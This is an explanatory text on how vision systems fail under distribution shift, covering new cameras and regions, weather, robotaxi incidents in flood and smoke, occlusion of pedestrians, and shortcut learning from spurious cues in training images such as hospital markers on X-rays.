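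Fine-tuned CLIP models have since scored well above 31 on the unseen cameras. Their scores on familiar cameras also rose, so the gap between the two has narrowed by less than the gain on unseen cameras.

### Satellite images across years and countries

In satellite images, the shift comes mostly from differences on the ground rather than from new camera angles. Cities build roads and shopping malls, and the same kind of building looks different in different countries. In the FMoW (Functional Map of the World) dataset in WILDS, a model must assign each image to one of 62 types of building or land use. The dataset draws on a collection of 523,846 images. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 onwards. Images from the years between are used to choose the model's settings. All five regions of the world appear in both the training and test sets, but far fewer training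 images come from Africa than from the Americas.

In one illustration from the paper, accuracy on the later images was 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. The official score is accuracy in the worst region, which averaged 32.3% over several training runs. When Koh and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of earlier and later images and tested it only on later ones, its worst-region accuracy was 48.6%. The 16.3-point gain must come from the training images, since both networks were tested the same way. It cannot be attributed entirely to the passage of time, though, because the mixture may also have changed the number of African images used in training.

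None of the three special training methods helped on FMoW; all scored between 30.0% and 31.7%. Here too, fine-tuned CLIP models have since done better than the 2020 networks. Koh and colleagues also cite work in which a method that made models more robust on a standard vision dataset consistently made them less robust on satellite images. A developer therefore cannot safely assume that a remedy for one kind of shift will work for another.

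Three other image datasets in WILDS test a change of place.

| Dataset | What the model does | What is new in the test | Score with familiar places in training | Score on new places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalWheat | Finds heads of wheat in photographs of fields | Countries | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| PovertyMap | Estimates household wealth from satellite images | Countries | 0.60 (correlation) | 0.45 |
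| Camelyon17 | Detects tumours in microscope images | Hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |

A model can score lower in a new region partly because the images there are harder, not only because they differ from its training images. Farmers grow wheat more densely in some regions than in others, for example, and crowded heads are harder for any model to separate. If a developer trains on European fields and compares the score there with the score in North America, the difference includes this extra difficulty, which would remain even if every training image were North American. For the wheat and poverty datasets, as for FMoW, the researchers avoided this problem by adding images from the test countries to the training set and keeping the test set fixed. They did not do this for the hospitals, so some of the 23-point fall there could reflect harder slides.

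These results don't show the usual effect of moving to a new place, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets where the shift caused a large drop. They left out several where it did not, including BDD100K, a collection of American driving scenes on which they tested object recognition across locations. A change of city can therefore have little effect on a driving system, while a change of camera lowers a wildlife system's score by a third. A developer cannot predict which of these to expect just from knowing that a system will be deployed in a new location.

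### Roads in fog, rain, snow and darkness

Weather is harder to study than place because the two tend to change together. Snowy driving images often come from snowy towns, with different roads and different cars. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) built *ACDC*, a set of 4,006 driving images, to separate weather from place. It has about a thousand images each of fog, night, rain and snow, and every image comes with a photograph of the same scene in normal conditions. The task is to label every pixel as road, car, person and so on.

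The people who labelled the images could also use the clear photograph in each pair to identify a dark smudge in the bad-weather one. They marked the regions they could not identify with certainty from the bad-weather image alone. Testers can then check whether a pedestrian the network missed was plainly visible or impossible for anyone to see.

Networks trained on Cityscapes, a collection of mostly German streets in fair weather and daylight, did much worse on ACDC than on Cityscapes, and night was generally the hardest of the four conditions. Further training on ACDC images recovered a good deal of the loss, as one would expect if much of the error came from unfamiliarity. Networks built on newer, larger pretrained models also do far better than those of 2021, consistent with the evidence that pretraining data can fill gaps in a developer's own collection.

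A benchmark like this measures how well a network labels single images. A vehicle also has to track objects, plan its actions and, in some designs, detect when its cameras have stopped working. Failures on the road can start at any of these stages.

### Robotaxis in floodwater

On 20 April 2026 an empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, drove into a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Next Web (2026) gives the location as San Antonio. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross and proceeded at reduced speed, according to the recall report Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

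Waymo left the report's field for the cause blank, but it described the defect as the vehicle's tendency on faster roads to "slow but not stop". This rules out the simplest explanation, that the system had never learned to recognise a flood, and suggests that the fault lay in the driving software's decision. However, muddy water looks much the same whether it is ten centimetres deep or a metre, so the system may have recognised the water and misjudged its depth. More images might help with that if they included clues such as how far the water reaches up other cars' wheels.

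As an interim remedy, on the day of the event, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and places with a greater risk of flooded high-speed roads. The report does not mention any retraining as part of this remedy.

Seven months later, the cars made the opposite mistake. Heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco on 18 November. In *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, Campbell (2026) reported that several robotaxis had caused traffic jams because they could not navigate the flooded streets. According to local accounts collected in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026), one car stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes, so other drivers had to steer into deeper water to pass. One passenger said his car had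 pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half. Another waited half an hour while remote staff tried to move her car to the next lane.

The cars evidently detected something, because they stopped. It is not clear from these reports whether they overestimated the depth, lacked a rule for driving around shallow water or simply waited for help, and no recall report covers the November event. Missing training images could be a cause, but this is unproven. Remote support was also slow, which has caused stalls before. According to the same accounts, 1,600 Waymo vehicles stalled during a power cut in 2025 because they needed a human operator's confirmation before crossing junctions with dead traffic lights, and the requests overwhelmed the operators.

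The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) reports that Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, though it did not pause the service until about 11 a.m. Waymo acted sooner before the next storm. According to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026), it announced on a Sunday that it would stop service at 4 a.m. the next day, citing forecasts of severe rain, exceptionally high tides and official safety warnings. A developer can make this kind of decision without any flood images, provided that the condition is forecast.

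### Robotaxis in smoke

Weather forecasts do not predict smoke from a building fire. On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi operated by Amazon-owned Zoox encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, where nobody had yet put out traffic cones. This happened in Las Vegas, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator then guided it backwards. Zoox released new software to its vehicles on 15 July and the next day submitted the recall report, which covers 105 vehicles.

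The stated defect is that the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" in certain situations. Zoox spent more than two weeks looking for the root cause, but here too the field for the cause is blank. The remedy does little to identify it, because a software update can deliver a retrained network or a rewritten driving rule, and can sometimes compensate for a weak sensor. Zoox described the update as an enhancement of an *existing* ability to detect smoke. This suggests that smoke was not entirely absent from its development data, although thick smoke across a road with no cones and fire engines behind it may have been. Zoox found no similar event in its records.

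NHTSA regards the problem as wider than one company. The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) quotes a letter from the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, to makers of self-driving vehicles. The letter refers to several cases of robotaxis driving into emergency scenes, and others of robotaxis failing to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. All of these are easy to list in advance. The wording again leaves open whether the vision model or the driving software failed.

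### Tesla's cameras in glare, dust and fog

The most detailed official inquiry into how weather affects vision systems concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers and brakes under a driver's supervision. In 2021 Tesla began removing radar from the system and relying on cameras alone. It also introduced software meant to detect when conditions have degraded the cameras' view and warn the driver. NHTSA opened an investigation of that software in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage, in March 2026. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

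NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. In other similar crashes in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The count may be too low, because Tesla said limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently. Tesla began developing an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

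These findings establish two failures, one in seeing the road and one in noticing that the view had become poor. They do not establish the reasons. In July 2026 the agency asked Tesla for the evidence that could. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) contains questions that bear on each candidate:

- On the sensors, it asks for the maximum distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in fog, smoke and glare, compared with clear conditions.
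- On the training images, it asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the training, validation and test sets of two versions of the software that detects a degraded view.
- On the software and its warnings, it asks for decision thresholds and error counts, and for the reasons behind a 2024 change that turned one alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

The second question is unusual because regulators rarely ask for a count of training images by condition. A count of zero would be direct evidence of a coverage gap. A large count would make the cameras or the thresholds more likely causes, though the images might still not resemble the crashes. The request covers only the warning software, not the network that detects other vehicles. Tesla had until 12 August to reply.

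Poor light also affected the operating hours of Tesla's robotaxis in Austin. The service began in June 2025, running from 6 a.m. to midnight. Tesla later moved closing time to 10 p.m., then to 11 p.m. in October 2026. Potter's *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* quotes the chief executive's explanation that the company was trying to avoid "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark".

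In the formula c√(Nm), this case has low contrast c, few photons N and, for a kitten at any distance, few pixels m. If the resulting signal is below the noise, no number of training images will make the kitten detectable, and Tesla would need more light or another sensor. If the signal is above the noise, training on dark, low-contrast animals could teach the model to detect it. Musk maintains that cameras see very well in the dark when the software works from the photon count, which would mean the signal is above the noise. Tesla has not published measurements that would show whether it is.

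Waymo's newest vehicles carry 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars, which measure distance with their own laser light, so the vehicles do not depend on street lighting. The extra sensors did not prevent the trouble with floods, because the difficulty was judging how a visible patch of water would affect the car.

### How Waymo prepared for snow

Waymo planned for snow well before offering rides in it. Its *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) sets out a four-step method for extending the service to snowy cities.

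To prepare for snow, Waymo first divides it into distinct conditions. Snow in the air can range from a light dusting to a whiteout, while the road may have fresh snow, slush, ice, tyre tracks or ploughed banks at its edges. Waymo's engineers collected driving data across this range in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. Heaters and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear, and Waymo trains the software to distinguish snow, slush, ice and bare road. When the software detects poor grip, it adjusts speed, acceleration and braking. Each car also shares the conditions it detects with the rest of the fleet in the city.

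Waymo validates its system on public roads, on closed tracks where engineers can deliberately make a car lose traction on ice, and in simulation. Simulation covers events too rare to wait for, such as the early 2025 snowfall in New Orleans, which Waymo describes as a once-in-a-century event. As the company expands its service, it follows rules about when its vehicles may operate in local conditions.

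Waymo's method splits "snow" into conditions that may have different error rates, sends cars to where each one occurs, and deals with the sensors and driving behaviour as well as the training data. It has no published results. Waymo reports "tens of thousands of miles" of snowy driving, less than a thousandth of the 100 million driverless miles it cites overall. Mileage is also a poor measure of coverage, because a thousand miles in one storm may contain only one kind of snow. The number of separate storms and the error rate in each type of snow would be better evidence of whether the cars are ready for Denver or Detroit.

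## Partly hidden objects

*Occlusion* occurs when something between the camera and an object hides part of it. Unlike snow or fog, it happens at almost every site and in all weather. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) reports that over 70% of the people in Caltech Pedestrian, a collection of American driving video, are partly or wholly hidden in at least one frame.

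### Why collections contain few hidden objects

Someone photographing a car usually stands where the whole car is in view. Research collections can also favor unobstructed objects. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) notes that UCO3D, a set of videos of single objects, contains little natural occlusion. In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020) cropped vehicles from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Their test set had 2,036 fully visible vehicles and only 73 with 60–80% of their area hidden.

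Labelling and scoring further reduce the number of partly hidden objects, because annotators must guess the extent of what they cannot see. For CityPersons, a set of street scenes, they draw a line from the top of a person's head to the feet, guessing either end if necessary. This line sets the size of a full-body box with fixed proportions, and the hidden share is calculated by comparing that box with one around the visible part. Caltech's annotators mark anyone who seems more than 80% hidden as fully occluded. The usual headline score on CityPersons covers only pedestrians who are at most 35% hidden, so a detector could miss everyone more hidden than that without lowering its score.

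Occlusion categories differ between datasets. A pedestrian who is 38% hidden counts as heavily occluded in CityPersons but slightly occluded in EuroCity Persons, so a developer cannot assume that an error rate for "heavy occlusion" on one dataset applies to the other.

### From a hidden part to an error

Hiding part of an object removes that part's contribution to the score for the right label, and some parts matter more than others. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, with labels showing which of 17 points on the body were visible. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of the pedestrians on average. The miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden than when it was visible. The difference was 12.2 points for a shoulder, elbow or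 wrist, and 4.7 for an eye, ear or nose.

These figures do not isolate the effect of each joint. A car that hides one knee usually hides the other leg too, and an eye also counts as hidden when the person faces away. The effect also varies between models. Hidden ankles raised the miss rate by about 33 points for YOLOv12-X, a general-purpose detector, but by only about 6 for Cascade R-CNN, which was trained on several large datasets before being specialised for pedestrians.

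An occluder's own features can push a classifier towards the wrong label. Kortylewski and colleagues covered 40–60% of each vehicle with either white boxes or cut-out pictures of other objects. VGG-16, an older standard network, recognised 92.0% of the vehicles behind boxes and 79.6% of those behind objects. The hidden area was similar in both cases, so the difference must come mostly from the occluder's appearance or shape.

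*Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) reports a test with 23 possible labels, mostly animals. When boxes hid more than half of the subject, a network called ResNeXt-50 scored 54.7% with white boxes and 26.7% with zebra-print ones. "Zebra" was one of the 23 labels, so the network may have been labeling the boxes instead of the subject.

A detector can also find a hidden object and then discard it. Detectors usually propose several boxes for each object, and a clean-up step called *non-maximum suppression* keeps the most confident box and deletes others that overlap it too much. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose one person stands partly in front of another of the same size, and their boxes have width w and a sideways offset of s. Then

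IoU = (w − s)/(w + s)

With an overlap threshold of 0.5, the clean-up step deletes one of two equal-sized boxes when they are offset sideways by less than a third of their width. A person more than two-thirds hidden behind another therefore disappears from the output, even if the network detected both people. Raising the threshold would keep that person but leave more duplicate boxes around people standing alone.

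When one person partly hides another, the detector sometimes draws a single box around both people, or a box around only the visible part of the hidden person. If that visible part fills 40% of the full-body box, the intersection over union (IoU) is 0.4, and a benchmark that requires at least 0.5 counts the person as a miss and the box as a false alarm.

### Why examples cannot cover every case

An object with ten parts, each either visible or hidden, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of visible and hidden parts, or 1,022 without the fully visible and fully hidden ones. Six, seven or eight parts can be hidden in 210 + 120 + 45 = 375 ways, so the 73 heavily hidden vehicles from COCO could show at most a fifth of those patterns. With eight viewpoints and twenty kinds of occluder, the 1,022 patterns become 163,520 cases.

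Real occluders produce fewer patterns, because they tend to hide neighbouring parts. If the ten parts lie in a row and the occluder hides one unbroken stretch, only 54 partial patterns remain. Fences and leaves are exceptions, and networks perform especially poorly on them. In tests by Kassaw and colleagues, the best network roughly matched people when solid boxes hid most of the subject, but did clearly worse than people when grids or slanted lines hid the same amount.

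A network does not need a training example of every pattern of hidden parts if it can detect the parts separately. Ten part detectors, all trained on fully visible objects, could in principle handle all 1,022 patterns in which some but not all of an object's ten parts are hidden.

### Compositional networks and vision transformers

Kortylewski and colleagues built this idea into a *compositional network*. It uses VGG-16 to compute features at each position p in the image. For each class and viewpoint m, it learns which features to expect at each position, such as those of a wheel at the lower left. From images without vehicles, it also learns what occluders tend to look like. The score for a class is

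s = maxₘ Σₚ max(Eₚ, Oₚ)

where Eₚ measures how well the features at p fit the expected part of the vehicle and Oₚ measures how well they fit an occluder. If a tree trunk hides the wheel, the network can treat that position as an occluder instead of as evidence against a car.

The researchers tested this network and VGG-16 on real photographs from COCO. They trained each network once on whole vehicles alone and once with artificial occluders pasted over them.

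| Network and training images | 0% hidden | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, whole vehicles | 99.1% | 88.7% | 78.8% | 63.0% |
| VGG-16, pasted occluders | 99.3% | 92.3% | 89.9% | 80.8% |
| Compositional, whole vehicles | 99.4% | 95.3% | 90.9% | 86.3% |
| Compositional, pasted occluders | 99.4% | 95.8% | 91.8% | 90.4% |

When both networks were trained only on whole vehicles, the compositional network recognised 17 more of the 73 most heavily hidden vehicles than the other network did. It recognised only four more than a VGG-16 trained on images with pasted occluders, a difference that could be due to chance.

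The advantage disappeared on more varied images. Kassaw and colleagues compared 14 combinations of network and training method, and the compositional network came last. Its accuracy fell from 66.7% on fully visible subjects to 32.1% on those more than half hidden, while VGG-16's fell from 75.5% to 43.0%. The researchers suggest that their dataset was more complex than the vehicle images. Animals also bend, which may not suit a model that expects parts in fixed positions.

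A *vision transformer* cuts an image into patches and learns how much weight each patch should give to every other, so it can give little weight to patches without useful information. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) divided ImageNet photographs into 196 patches and blacked out a random half of them. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, classified 0.1% of these images correctly, while a transformer of similar size classified 70% correctly. A larger transformer still classified 37% correctly with 90% of the patches blacked out.

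This test exaggerates how much transformers help with ordinary occlusion. Blacking out random patches leaves a little of most parts of an object visible, and each black square exactly covers one of the transformer's patches. On the real photographs used by Kassaw and colleagues, the best transformer scored 59.7% when more than half the subject was hidden, compared with 46.8% for ResNet-50. The transformer was already 10 points ahead on fully visible subjects, so most of its 13-point lead was not due to occlusion.

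On a smaller set without blurred or tiny images, people's accuracy also fell, from 94.7% on fully visible subjects to 80.0% on those more than half hidden, while the best transformer's fell from 94.0% to 77.2%. Much of the remaining error therefore seems to occur because the occluder removes information.

### Tests of newer detectors and multimodal models

Gilroy and colleagues tested seven older detectors on 820 pedestrians who were between 0% and 99% hidden. For most, the share of pedestrians found began to fall markedly once more than half of the body was hidden. More recently, *Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026) trained the YOLOv8x detector on KITTI, a set of German driving images, and tested it on other images from the same set. The detector missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians, 10% of partly hidden ones and 27% of largely hidden ones.

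Multimodal (vision-language) models do worse than people at interpreting partly hidden objects, even though they have learned what many whole objects look like. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Visible*, tested 22 of these models with 4,588 multiple-choice questions about photographs to which they had added a computer-generated object. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 62.2%, compared with 89.6% for people and 35% for guessing. When the models had to choose the right description of the complete object from four options, their average accuracy fell from 57.3% when less than a fifth of the object was hidden to 36.8% when at least two-fifths was.

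Many of these questions require a model to infer what the hidden part looks like, which is harder than naming an object from its visible part. But models also made errors on the simpler task of noticing occlusion. Gemini-2.5-Pro correctly judged whether an object was partly hidden 76.7% of the time, compared with 96.7% for people. All 22 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do considerably better.

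### Real occlusion and pasted patches

Pasting patches onto photographs takes little work, and the developer knows exactly how much of the object each patch hides. But the resulting error rates can be too optimistic. Swin, the best type of transformer in the comparison by Kassaw and colleagues, scored 89.1% on fully visible subjects.

| Share of subject hidden | White boxes | Real occluders |
|---|---|---|
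| Up to half | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| More than half | 72.2% | 59.4% |

Occlusion may not explain all of Swin's 30-point drop between fully visible subjects and those more than half hidden. On the smaller set, which leaves out blurred and tiny images, the drop was 17 points, the same as with white boxes. Under lighter occlusion, though, Swin still lost 9 points with real occluders on the smaller set, but less than one with white boxes.

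Pasted patches are more reliable for choosing between models, since the 14 combinations ranked in much the same order with them as with real occluders. One exception was ViT, a plain vision transformer, which came eighth when real occluders hid up to half the subject and last with every kind of pasted occluder. Cut-out objects may give more realistic error rates than boxes. VGG-16 scored 62.2% on vehicles heavily hidden by pasted objects and 63.0% on vehicles heavily hidden by real ones, although the underlying photographs differed.

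Training on images with pasted occluders raised VGG-16's accuracy on real, heavily hidden vehicles from 63.0% to 80.8%, and training with plain square masks raised it to 75.3%. Onyenweaku and colleagues had less success with pedestrians. Masking parts of the training images raised average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both misses and false alarms, by 0.041 on KITTI's hard cases. The best masking method for CityPersons brought no gain on that dataset's hard cases.

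Masking did not help in a new city either. On 350 street images from Lagos, the KITTI detector scored 0.448 without masking and 0.415 with it, a difference within the variation between training runs. A detector trained on CityPersons scored 0.736. The two training datasets differ in size, camera and labelling as well as variety, so the cause of the improvement is unclear, but the choice of real training images mattered far more than the masks. Gains from artificial occluders can carry over to real ones in similar photographs, but they may not hold in a new place.

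### Estimating occlusion from geometry

How often objects will be hidden depends largely on where things stand, so a developer can estimate it before taking any images. Take a camera at height H and an obstacle of height b at distance a. At a greater distance d, the obstacle hides everything below the height

z = H − (H − b)d/a

Suppose a parked car 1.5 metres high is 20 metres from a camera, and a person 1.7 metres tall stands two metres behind the car. If the camera is at windscreen height, also 1.5 metres, the car hides the lowest 88% of the person. It hides 62% from a camera on a 6-metre pole and 26% from one on a 12-metre pole. The car hides the legs first, and in tests by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, hidden legs were associated with the largest rise in missed detections.

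In a crowd, the occluders are other people. Suppose they stand at random, λ per square metre, with width w and height h, and the camera is at least as high as their heads. A point at height z on a person at distance d is then visible with probability

P = exp(−λwd(h − z)/(H − z))

A crowd of people of height h and width w can block a camera's view of a point at height z, a horizontal distance d away. If the camera's height H is at least h, the line of sight is below head height only for the last d(h − z)/(H − z) metres, measured horizontally. Anyone whose centre is within w/2 of that stretch blocks the view. If people are scattered at random, the chance of a clear view is e^(−n), where n is the expected number of people blocking it. With one person per ten square metres, each half a metre wide and 1.7 metres tall, a camera at head height has a 37% chance of seeing a given person's feet from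 20 metres away, while a camera at 6 metres has a 75% chance.

*Crowd Size Estimation for Non-Uniform Spatial Distributions with mmWave Radar* (2024) derives a related formula for disc-shaped people and lets the crowd's density vary from place to place. It still treats each person's visibility as independent, whereas real people walk in groups and form queues. *What we see and What we don't see* (2021) uses recordings of real crowds instead of random positions. Its simulation replaces one pedestrian at a time with a robot and counts the sensing rays that other people block. Occlusion was severe in the HERMES recordings but not in the ETH and Zara recordings, so a developer needs to know the crowd density at the actual site.

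With a 3D model of the site, a developer can include walls and furniture too. *SynBody* (2023) estimates the hidden share of each body by casting random rays from a virtual camera to the body and counting how many hit something else first. Furniture can make a large difference. In *OmniRobotHome* (2026), under idealised visibility, fewer than ten cameras would have been enough for at least two to see nearly every joint of a person, but in a furnished room 19 were needed to reach 95%.

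Pilot images can be used to check these estimates, even without occlusion labels. Onyenweaku and colleagues estimate a pedestrian's distance from the height of the detector's box, then compare it with the distance to the nearest surface inside the box. If something stands in front of the person, the second distance is too short. Given one heavily hidden and one fully visible KITTI pedestrian, this method picked out the hidden one 91% of the time. It did not work well on a real recording from a robot's camera 19 centimetres above the ground, and it cannot count people the detector has missed.

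A developer can use geometry to estimate the share q(c) of objects at each level of occlusion, but needs another source for the error rate R(c). If the developer expects 50% of pedestrians to be fully visible, 30% partly hidden and 20% largely hidden, the KITTI miss rates give 0.5 × 3% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.2 × 27% = 9.9%. The results from Lagos suggest the true figure could be much higher in a different city. If even 9.9% is too high, the developer can raise the camera, add a second one at another angle, or exclude hidden objects from the ODD, as the designers of one runway-detection system did.

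## Spurious cues learned from the training images

Snow and parked cars cause errors when they hide the object or are missing from the training images. A model can also fail because of something its training images contain. The usual illustration is a story in which an army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network classifies even the held-out photographs perfectly, but does no better than chance on a new set. The photographers had taken every tank picture on a cloudy day and every picture of empty woods on a sunny one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

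The tank experiment probably never happened. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern collected versions of the story from the early 1990s onwards that disagree about whose tanks they were, whether they were photographed in sunshine, and how the army found the mistake. None leads back to a report of the experiment. The best-known early version comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman (jefftk) noted that Dreyfus called the story a "legend" in one text and dropped the word from a nearly identical passage in another.

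Two real events of the early 1960s may have inspired the tank story. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall built a system that recognised tanks in aerial photographs, and Kanal recalled that it worked well enough for the US Army to classify the final reports. Preliminary studies for the system had already considered a filter that removes absolute brightness. At around the same time, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin heard a talk on tank detection and suggested from the audience that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Fredkin does not mention any test of this idea in his account. Gwern guesses that as people retold the story, they began to report Fredkin's suggestion as a finding.

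Similar mistakes have happened. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose students photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. The alcohol formed bubbles in patterns that varied from day to day. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a *saliency map*, which highlights the pixels that most affect the output, showed that it relied on the bubbles, not the insects. Researchers use the term *shortcut learning* when a model relies on a spurious cue instead of the features its developers intended.

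### Why training favours any feature that predicts the label

In a hypothetical training set with equal numbers of cow and camel photographs, 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. The training loss depends only on how well the model's outputs match the labels, so learning to associate either grass or horns with "cow" lowers it.

A classifier might use only the background, labeling grass "cow" and sand "camel". Its accuracy is then the share of images in which the animal stands on its usual ground. This is 95% on the held-out test set, 50% where animal and background are unrelated, and 5% where the link is reversed, as it might be in a country with desert dairy farms and camels in grassy paddocks.

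This classifier gets the same overall test score as one that recognises the animals themselves and errs on 5% of images for some other reason. In the formula Σ p(c)R(c), each of the four combinations of animal and background is a condition c. The classifier that relies on the background has an error rate of 0% on two of these conditions and 100% on the other two, which together make up only 5% of the test images.

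### Why a simple cue can win over shape

A classifier can learn the animals' shapes and still follow the background. Suppose its shape detector is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the background. The best way to combine two independent clues is to add their log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which come to 2.94 for the background and 2.20 for the shape. For a cow on sand whose shape the detector reads correctly, the total in favour of "cow" is

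2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74

which is a probability of 32%, so the classifier answers "camel". The background wins every such conflict, and the classifier gives exactly the same answers as one that never looked at the animal. On images like the training images, no other way of combining these two clues would be more accurate.

The order in which a network learns features can also favour the background. Grass shows in the colour of almost any patch of the picture, while a cow's outline changes with its pose and distance, so a network will often fit the colour first. With the usual logarithmic loss, each image pulls on a feature's weight in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. At the start p is 0.5, and the average pull towards a perfect shape feature is 0.5. Once the network has fitted the background, p is 0.95 on most images and 0.05 on the exceptions,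 and the average pull is

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

That is less than a fifth of what it was. Training still rewards learning the shape, but much more weakly.

A large network can also remove the remaining loss by memorising the exceptions. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created the standard test of this, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted 95% of the waterbirds onto water and 95% of the landbirds onto land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. A ResNet-50 classified every training image correctly. On new images its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst *group* (one combination of bird and background) was only 60.0%.

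Waterbirds on land are only 1.2% of the training images, so even a 40% error rate on them would barely change the average.

### Hospitals as a cue for disease

The clearest demonstration with real images comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources: the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% at each of the others. (Part of the difference came from labelling, because the Mount Sinai labels also counted reports that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.)

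A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places. AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. On the Indiana images, the same network reached 0.815. Its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It did better on the mixture than on either part because it could raise its AUC on the mixture by recognising which hospital each image came from.

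In the combined Mount Sinai and NIH collections, a model can predict pneumonia well just by recognising the hospital. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the images with pneumonia, and NIH supplied 80% of the images without it. A rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861.

Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the cue. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall but different rates at the two hospitals.

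| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored on images from the hospitals it was trained on, but its score on the Indiana images did not improve. When pneumonia rates were equal across the training hospitals, the network scored almost the same on familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. It is less certain whether the cue also made the network worse in Indiana, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia and the estimates are therefore imprecise.

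A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture. Cropping it out would not have helped much, because in a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 of an image's 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

Images collected at a single hospital can also contain spurious cues. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different makers, and the archive stored one department's images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41% against 33%), so a network could have learned to use this storage setting to predict disease. The researchers noticed the difference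 only when they looked through the images by hand.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee's *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* examined a more extreme case, in which positive X-rays came from one source and negative ones from another. Several groups had built COVID-19 detectors this way. The researchers trained a network on 408 positive X-rays from an online repository, many of them cropped from scientific papers, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Its AUC was 0.992 on held-out images but 0.76 on X-rays from Spain, a loss of about half its advantage over guessing. A network trained on the Spanish images, where positives and negatives came from the same region, scored 0.995 on held-out images and 0.70 on the first dataset. The Spanish negatives all came from one hospital and the positives from several, so the network could still learn differences between hospitals.

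To identify the cues, the researchers swapped the small text markers that show the patient's left or right side. On one negative X-ray, a marker from a positive image raised the estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. Almost none of 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size had as large an effect.

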